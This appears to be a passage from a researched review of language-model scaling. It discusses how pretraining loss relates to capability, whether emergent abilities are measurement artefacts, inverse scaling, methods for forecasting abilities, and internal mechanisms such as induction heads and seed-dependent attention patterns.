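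| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 nats in loss but by 22 points in score. Epoch AI found that the best models on the public index have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress for the whole field. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Similarly, but with a smaller gap in scores, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

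These comparisons are strong evidence that loss alone doesn't determine a finished model's ability. They are less informative about whether a better base model helps. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is more useful for that question, since OpenAI trained neither as a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 nats lower, and it scores 10 points higher. Some of those points may come from improvements in post-training between the two releases, but the difference is in the direction Pachocki would expect.

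Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a reasonable summary of the table if "bound" is read loosely. A developer could spoil a good base model with bad post-training, so the lower bound holds only for models given competent, standard post-training. The scores don't show whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only brings out ability the model already had.

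Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, which is part of the difficulty. Perplexity is measured on text that already exists, so it does not reflect a model's ability to work through a problem in 5,000 tokens of its own, check the result and start again, though doing so may lead the model to the right answer on a benchmark.

The gap between loss and ability is harder to dismiss because the two began improving faster at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the best models began improving roughly twice as fast on the public index in the second half of 2024, mostly because of OpenAI. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. In 2026 its loss began to fall several times faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a matching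 acceleration.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed on 5 December. They suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts a single token and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens together. Both capability indexes let models write as much as they need, so progress of either kind raises the score. The balance between the two kinds of progress has changed over time in OpenAI's models. If the company gained mostly from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from pretraining in 2026, the index could rise steadily while the rate of improvement in loss changed.

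METR labels the note a hypothesis that has had less review than its reports. The idea is plausible, but it can explain almost any mismatch unless someone measures the use of output tokens separately. It's also possible that the fall in loss overstates the improvement outside code, as Ord suspects, or that a given fall in loss now adds fewer points to the index. Testing OpenAI's models with a fixed and very small allowance of output tokens would check the hypothesis directly. If it is right, their scores should then follow the loss much more closely.

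Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress among open-weight models is not reflected in their loss. The estimate comes from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. With loss held fixed, predicted scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the period, and 6.9 is 52 percent of that.

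Ivanov addressed two common complaints about loss by adjusting for differences between tokenisers and by using only text from after the models' training data ended, which no model could have memorised. He measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), and the choice of mixture hardly changed the result. That weakens Ord's objection as a general point, but it can't rule out that OpenAI's own training data contained an unusual amount of code.

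The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, which is a good fit for only two inputs. But newer models also tend to have lower losses, so separating the contributions of date and loss depends on models that depart from this pattern, such as small recent ones. There can't be many of these among 19 models, which helps explain the wide interval of 35 to 75 percent. Restricting the sample further, such as to one developer, moved the estimate more, though it stayed within the margins of error. The release date also stands for everything apart from loss that changes over time, including any tendency of developers to train for the benchmarks in the index.

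The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the first claim. Loss tracks average ability well among models with similar post-training, but poorly when comparing ordinary chat models with reasoning models.

Pachocki also proposes that developers use loss to set common limits and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan would also measure capability after post-training, test whether models can evade monitoring and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on loss but warn that developers could game it.

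### Forecasting a particular task

Researchers usually forecast a model's score on a single task in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the model's loss before training it, then use a second curve, fitted to smaller models, to convert that loss into a score. Errors in the first step can grow in the second. Suppose accuracy on a test rises steadily from 25 to 75 percent as the loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss, about 1 percent, then shifts the predicted accuracy by 5 percentage points.

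The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The predictions were good for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending the earlier scores would have given the wrong prediction.

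In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave the most direct early evidence that loss determines performance on individual tasks. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, saved copies during training, and tested the copies on 12 sets of questions. A small model trained for longer and a large model trained for less time scored about the same when they had reached the same loss. On some of the tests, including school mathematics problems and exam questions in many subjects, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below about 2.2, and then improved.

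A comparison of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, found that models of different sizes at the same perplexity were making most of their progress on a similar subset of tokens. Size seems to matter largely because it allows a model to reach a lower loss, at least when one team trains all the models by the same recipe.

That condition limits how the threshold can be used. Du's team kept the training text, tokeniser and architecture fixed, and a loss of 2.2 on their text does not correspond to any particular loss on another team's text. They also found the threshold from models on both sides of it. Someone who had only the models with losses above 2.2 would have seen flat scores and could not have told whether, or at what loss, they would improve. How much such thresholds depend on the way researchers score the answers is a separate question.

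In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell in only 39 percent of them. In the others it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small changes in the set-up could also change the results. Measuring the loss on different text, for example, could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

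This is consistent with the good fit that Ivanov found. An index averages many tasks, so the jump on one and the dip on another partly cancel out, and the average is much smoother than its components. But the average is not enough to predict whether the next model will be able to do a specific task.

Small experiments are more reliable for comparisons. In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text and tested whether the small models' results predicted which of two collections would produce the better large model. Ranking the collections by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fitting scaling laws across several sizes, a more elaborate method, did no better for the same computing power.

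Choosing the better of two datasets is easier than forecasting a score, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change which one ranks higher. The study's target models were also small, only about seven times the size of the models used to make the predictions. Methods like the ones Davidson describes, whose benefits appear only at much larger scales, would fail such a trial. So a developer can sensibly use small runs to discard poor training data, but still have little idea what the final model, trained on the good data, will be able to do.

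As a forecast, OpenAI's chart has the same weakness. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Branwen admitted the same about GPT-3 in 2020, and six years of further models don't seem to have changed it. Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't name a task, so it would be hard to say afterwards that the prediction had failed. The range includes 0.693, where the average probability of the correct token reaches one half, but there is no known reason why that point should be special.

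### Whether lowering the loss causes ability

Loss is a measurement, and some ways of lowering it might not improve a model. Ivanov and Larsen's team both use the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still write excellent programs and proofs with the other 25 letters. A more plausible causal claim is that what a model learns in order to predict text better also enables it to do other things.

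Du's results are the best support for the view that lower prediction error means greater ability, because models of different sizes had the same abilities once they had the same loss. If size contributed something of its own, the 32-billion-parameter model should have performed better than smaller models with the same loss. But the fixed training recipe may also have led all the models to learn the same things in the same order. Loss would then indicate how much each model had learned without influencing its abilities, much as a child's height roughly indicates how well the child reads without influencing it.

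Experiments that vary how models are built and trained separate the two possibilities. Hong Liu and colleagues did this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), using simplified artificial languages for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models that all reached that minimum but differed in how well they did on later tasks. Larger models did better, as did models whose training continued after the loss had stopped improving, and the choice of training algorithm also mattered. Since the loss was identical, it can't have caused the differences. The researchers' explanation is that many parameter settings predict a text equally well, and training tends towards some of them more than others.

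How much this matters for the largest models is uncertain, since their loss on real text is presumably still above its minimum. While the loss is still falling, most of what a model learns may help with both prediction and other tasks. We can't tell from the published figures for commercial models, because their developers changed the data, the architecture and the post-training together. A better-controlled test would be to give the same post-training to base models that have different losses and were made by different recipes. If the models with lower loss were then more capable, whatever the recipe, that would support Pachocki's view much more strongly than a chart of successive releases can.

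## Sudden gains in ability and how they are measured

Prediction error falls steadily as models grow, but scores on some tasks stay flat and then jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have forecast it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. This definition combines two claims, that the ability appears suddenly and that it appears unpredictably. Either can be true without the other. For example, water boils suddenly but at a known temperature.

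### The curves that started the dispute

Wei and colleagues collected published results from several model families. On each task below, models up to a certain size did about as well as guessing or scored close to zero, and larger ones did much better.

| Task | Models | Parameters where scores rose | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
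| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Questions that invite common false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also counted a technique as emergent if it was useless or harmful in small models but helped large ones. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, improved the scores of Google's LaMDA models on mathematical word problems only once they reached about 68 billion parameters.

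The word-meaning test illustrates why people took the claim seriously. GPT-3 had failed it, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM then passed the test with the same general design and about eight times as much computing power.

The sizes in the table depend on the model as well as the task. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. They also found no clear trend in which kinds of task showed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Arithmetic, the best-known example, was less likely to show a jump than they had expected.

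All these curves describe models from 2020 to 2022, and current models do three-digit sums easily. It is an open question whether new abilities still appear in this way and whether anyone can predict them.

### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from a loss L that falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is then p = e^(−L), which also changes smoothly. Suppose that an answer has n tokens and that a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is

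pⁿ = e^(−nL)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of each token being right | Loss in nats | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first improvement raises the number of correct tokens from 5 out of 10 to 9 out of 10, but it raises the share of perfect answers from almost nothing to 35 percent. Small tests exaggerate this contrast. A model that gets 0.1 percent of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and so appear to lack the ability altogether.

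Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in scores even when the answer is a single letter, because a model gets the mark only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If there are two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, improves only from 0.27 to 0.23.

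Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation by giving GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they required exact answers, the ability seemed to appear abruptly for answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pⁿ predicts.

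They then surveyed BIG-Bench and found that at most 5 of its 39 scoring methods showed signs of a jump on any task. Two methods, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for over 92 percent of the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand as emergent, though that percentage depends partly on how many tasks use those two methods. LaMDA, whose outputs were public, provides better evidence. When the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice marking and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

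Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. Autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, made steadily smaller errors as they grew. But they seemed to abruptly gain the ability to rebuild images when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff. Networks that classified handwritten characters also showed a jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

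The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, but said explicitly that language models might still have real emergent abilities.

The formula also assumes that the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Programs often use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token, so a correct token with a probability of 0.4 is certain to be chosen if every other token is less probable. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) covers this case by replacing p with the probability that the correct token ranks among the model's top few choices. This probability also changes smoothly with model size, and raising it to the power n gives the same curve,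 flat at first and then steep.

### What survives of the original claim

Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact success. Wei's example is a user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user needs 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. By this argument, the gains are still sudden, at least for anyone who has to use the model. A program that is right 90 percent of the time is useful in a way that one that is right 0.1 percent of the time is not, however smoothly p rose in between. But the argument doesn't show that the gains are unpredictable, because someone who knew n and could forecast p would know roughly when the jump was coming.

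Wei also argued that sudden gains were unpredictable, because nobody had shown that smooth scores could forecast exact success. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2024) soon provided some evidence that they could. Its method samples answers to a problem until one is right, so it can measure a success rate of one in a thousand where an ordinary test would record zero. Hu and colleagues predicted the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, with a deviation of 0.05 percent. But they also found tasks on which improvement sped up in a way that no standard scaling law could fit.

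Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, accepts the mathematics but thinks much of the unpredictability remains. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps steadily higher, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks have a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If we knew the steps and the success rate on each, we could calculate when the whole task would become possible. But we usually don't know how to break the task down, especially before anyone has solved it.

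Under this formula, success on long answers is also harder to forecast, because any error in the forecast loss is multiplied by n. If the forecast is wrong by 0.01 nats per token, the predicted success rate is wrong by about 10 percent of its value on a ten-token answer and by a factor of about 22,000 on a 1,000-token answer. This calculation overstates the problem for current reasoning models, which can notice and correct mistakes, but that ability would also have to be forecast.

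Some tasks show abrupt gains even under smooth scores, and these cases are the most direct evidence that ability can improve suddenly. Wei points to a BIG-Bench task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss curve bends sharply at the model size where the ordinary score rises. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored MMLU and a test of common-sense questions by the probability of the correct answer and still found a jump in each. They add that Du's team observed something similar, so the loss thresholds described earlier are not just caused by strict scoring.

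A smooth score can also give a false impression of gradual learning. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among small LaMDA models whose accuracy was still at chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks they examined, loss on the wrong answers fell as well, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The averages for right and wrong answers separated only at about the size where accuracy rose, so on these tasks, at least, much of the early improvement wasn't progress in telling right answers from wrong ones.

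The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported sudden gains but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps to models abruptly learning attention patterns, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) links them to variation across random seeds.

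### Scores that fall as models grow

Extrapolating from smaller models is even less reliable if the trend can change direction. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time, so faulty answer keys don't explain the models' poor scores.

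McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. Larger models may rely more on memorised text, so that when told to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", they change it to "priors". They may imitate errors in human reasoning. They may do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a familiar question while ignoring an added "not". They may also draw the wrong lesson from examples in the prompt. In the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend, every example bet turns out as its odds suggest, but the bet in the final question does not.

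Many of these trends soon reversed at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same 11 tasks to PaLM, which was trained with nearly five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that distracts from it, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can ignore it and do what the prompt asks.

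This recovery was often modest, and the largest model frequently did no better than the smallest. Changing the prompt helped more. A single worked example turned the four declining trends into flat or U-shaped ones, and examples with written reasoning made scores on four tasks rise steadily with model size. A decline under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that larger models lack the ability.

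GPT-4 later scored about 100 percent on the betting task, according to a comment under *inverse scaling prize second round winners*. The commenter notes that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid the mistake, in which case its size might have had little to do with the score. GPT-4 still corrected a misspelling it had been told to repeat. On another task, where the prompt tells the model to ignore any later instructions, McKenzie and colleagues found that performance improved with size and then declined.

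The original examples mostly no longer predict how larger models will perform, but researchers keep finding new ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models do worse than smaller ones, making up between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark. Requiring shorter answers reversed the order, so here too the larger models could do better than their scores suggested. The paper calls the effect very large, but some of that is expected because the researchers selected problems on which the larger models had done worse.

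*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports similar results for models that process both images and text. On 13 kinds of task, including jigsaws and combining several views of a scene, a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family in at least three of the four families tested. Comparisons between pairs of models are weaker evidence than a steady decline across many sizes. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason before answering.

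### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when an ability would appear using only models that didn't yet have it. They fine-tuned these models, which means training already trained models a little further, here on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models show the ability at a higher loss than untuned ones, and with more examples it appears at an even higher loss, in weaker models. If this shift follows a regular curve, researchers can measure it with small models and estimate the loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

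They describe the score on a task as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing and E is the loss at which improvement begins. A sets how fast the score rises after that. They then let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They fitted all the constants together, using copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training and fine-tuned on different amounts of data. To forecast E for an untuned model, they set D to the number of examples that fit in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

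They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and every forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point. That margin is wide, since by Hoffmann's formula 0.1 nats is about the difference in loss between models with 3 and 13 billion parameters trained on the same text, but many of the errors were much smaller. The method also couldn't forecast very far ahead. For MMLU and school mathematics problems, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the point. For common-sense questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical, it needed models that had used about half. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores reached much further ahead, but it relied on smaller models that could already solve some of the problems.

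Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues also predicted, but couldn't check, that a larger model trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that would have happened anyway or brings out something the model could already do.

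*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applied the method to SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, using models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5 percent to as much as 44 percent. The fitted curves accounted for 95 and 99 percent of the variation in scores, but these figures measure how well the curves describe the models used to fit them. A real test of the method would be whether a larger, untuned model gained the ability at the predicted point.

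A related method makes the task easier without changing the model. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their choice of tokens, and varied the amount of help. Small models that scored close to zero without help improved smoothly as the help increased. The researchers fitted one formula to both model size and amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast a larger model's unaided score.

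They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the mathematics score of a model trained with 10²³, and came within 3 percentage points of its true value, 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models was wrong by 13 points, and adding models trained with a hundred times more computing power reduced its error only to 12. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This forecast reaches much further than the fourfold one by Snell and colleagues, and it weakens the claim that a flat row of scores near zero can't be used to predict later scores.

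However, the forecasts were less accurate without averaging over several training runs with different random seeds. When most model sizes had only the original run, the mean error on the mathematics test rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The main results also leave out any benchmark on which every model in a family scored zero, so they can't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear. A developer would need to know that rate when deciding whether to worry about a dangerous ability.

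Ranking models is easier than forecasting their scores. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tries to identify which base models will become the best programming agents after post-training, even though many of them can't yet complete a task. Its three methods use records of successful work by other, already post-trained models. Across ten pairs of base and post-trained models, the rankings agreed closely with the later SWE-bench scores.

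All these methods require an existing test, and the hints and rankings also require examples of success. They can make it less surprising when a known ability appears, but they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei considered such abilities part of what makes emergence notable, and a better scoring rule doesn't reveal them.

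## What changes inside a model when an ability appears

The evidence about sudden gains so far comes from test scores. Researchers can also save copies of a model throughout its training and compare the last copy that lacks an ability with the first copy that has it. Several teams have done this with fairly small models, and others have trained the same model hundreds of times to find out how much depends on chance. In the cases they examined closely, the model had often changed which earlier tokens it draws on.

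### Attention heads and induction heads

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, keeps a list of numbers for every token and updates the lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. An untrained head spreads its weight roughly evenly, but a trained one may put nearly all of it on a single token.

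The most closely studied example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define by a simple behaviour. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more probable. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer. For the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the process runs as follows:

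1. The earlier head adds to each token's numbers a record of the token before it. The numbers for "sat" now include the information that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head gives most of its weight to the token whose record matches "cat", which is "sat".
3. The induction head copies this token towards the output, which raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The second step uses the result of the first, so the process normally needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found that ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads. The same steps work for any two tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so the model does not need to have stored the pair.

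### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, a measure of in-context learning that doesn't depend on any particular task. The difference was under 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4 nats, and it hardly changed afterwards. Induction heads formed in the same period. So many predictions improved at once that the change shows up as a bump in the average loss, where a gain on a single task would normally be too small to see.

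The researchers also looked at individual predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After the change, models were better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. They were worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and an induction head would make the same mistake.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so the team also ran interventions. They altered the architecture so that a single layer could carry out both steps, and one-layer models then developed in-context learning too. When they removed induction heads from small trained models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared in those built only from attention layers. For their large models, they had only correlational evidence.

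Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, saw the same timing in a small model, whose loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as its induction circuits formed. However, learning a task from worked examples may depend on different attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attribute it to function vector heads, although they find that these are correlated with induction heads. Induction heads are therefore good evidence that a model can acquire a general procedure suddenly, but they probably don't account for everything people call in-context learning.

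### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most charts of ability against size show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues instead trained small transformers from 250 random seeds at each size on counting, and from 200 on addition. In the counting task, a model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out every number from the first to the second. Both tasks tested whether the models could generalise to longer problems than any in training. The counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60, while the addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40.

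At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. The shape of a scaling curve therefore depends partly on the random seed. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a curve that stayed low and then jumped, while seed 205 gave one that rose steadily, even though the data and training settings were the same.

Using the same seed at every size doesn't link the runs, because it produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. Each point on the curve is effectively a new draw. Suppose that 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 70 percent at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see one of four results:

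| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 49% | A sudden gain |
| Fails | Fails | 21% | An ability still out of reach |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 21% | An ability that both sizes have |
| Succeeds | Fails | 9% | Inverse scaling |

The last row may also be relevant to large models. As Zhao's team made the models wider, average accuracy on the counting task fell and then rose, while the average among successful runs kept improving. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. Some of the U-shaped curves in large models could have the same cause, but nobody can tell from one run per size.

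On addition, the share of runs that got more than 20 percent of answers right grew gradually over most of the range of model sizes, as did the average score of those runs. But successful runs appeared abruptly when models went from two layers to three, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. They found a similar limit in counting, where one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but all failed on longer ones, no matter how wide the models were. Real size thresholds therefore exist, but they can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds.

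Schaeffer and colleagues showed that counting only perfect answers as correct can by itself make smooth progress look like a jump, so Zhao's team also used a continuous score. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses across answers. The runs still formed two clusters, so the scoring rule had not created them.

### Repeating the experiment with a pretrained model

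Hundreds of full training runs of a large model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They repeated this 80 times for each mix.

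| Share of MMLU questions in the mix | Result across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs scored close to 0 |
| 10% | One cluster stayed near 0 and the other reached 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All runs scored around 25% or higher |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a score of 0 means the model wasn't giving valid answers. The sudden gain here is mostly in the ability to answer in the required form. The two clusters at 10 percent remained when the team measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy, but the runs' loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster. Two runs can therefore have almost the same overall prediction error even though only one of them has learned a certain skill.

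A larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored around 25 percent or higher in every run on the 10 percent mix. This is consistent with the idea that larger models succeed more reliably, but the larger model was also trained for five passes through its data and the smaller one for only two, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

Randomising the top of a model is also only a substitute for retraining it from scratch. All 80 runs started with the same lower layers, including most of what those layers had learned in the original training. Full retraining might produce more variation, because the lower layers would differ too, or less, because the model would have far more data from which to learn the skill.

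Training runs can also learn different rules when two rules fit the training data equally well. Zhao's team trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead gets this question wrong, but both rules fit every question in the training data. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, and a few applied the wrong one every time. Most three-layer models scored around 70 percent, which suggests they followed neither rule consistently.

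Differences between seeds go beyond single tasks. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the complete next-token predictions of five runs at each of several model sizes. The runs first became more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. They then became less alike as they began to use context, and slowly became more alike again from about the time that induction heads formed, except in the smallest models. Loss fell throughout, even while the runs were becoming less alike.

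### Copying attention patterns from a later model

Zhao's experiments show that runs differ, but not what differs inside them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues looked for these internal differences in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at 154 points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In their main task, the model sees a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number.

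Larger models learned this more often and, on average, earlier. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Within a run, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Two attention heads, which had spread their attention roughly evenly, changed at the same time. One began attending to the previous token and the other to the number the model had to copy, much like the pair in an induction circuit.

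To find out whether these changes mattered, the researchers used activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some of a network's internal values with values saved from another run and observing the effect on the output. The saved values usually come from the same model given a different input. Baherwani and colleagues kept the input the same and took the values from a later copy of the model:

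1. They gave the prompt to the first saved copy that could do the task and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They gave the same prompt to the copy saved just before it, which could not yet do the task, and replaced one head's attention pattern with the recorded one. The earlier copy computed everything else with its own weights.
3. They noted how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for every head.
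4. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

The earlier copy could now do most of what the later one could. Apart from information about which tokens to use, it already had nearly everything it needed to give the right answer. The researchers got similar results on three other tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In the last task, a head shifted much of its weight from "John" to the correct name, "Mary".

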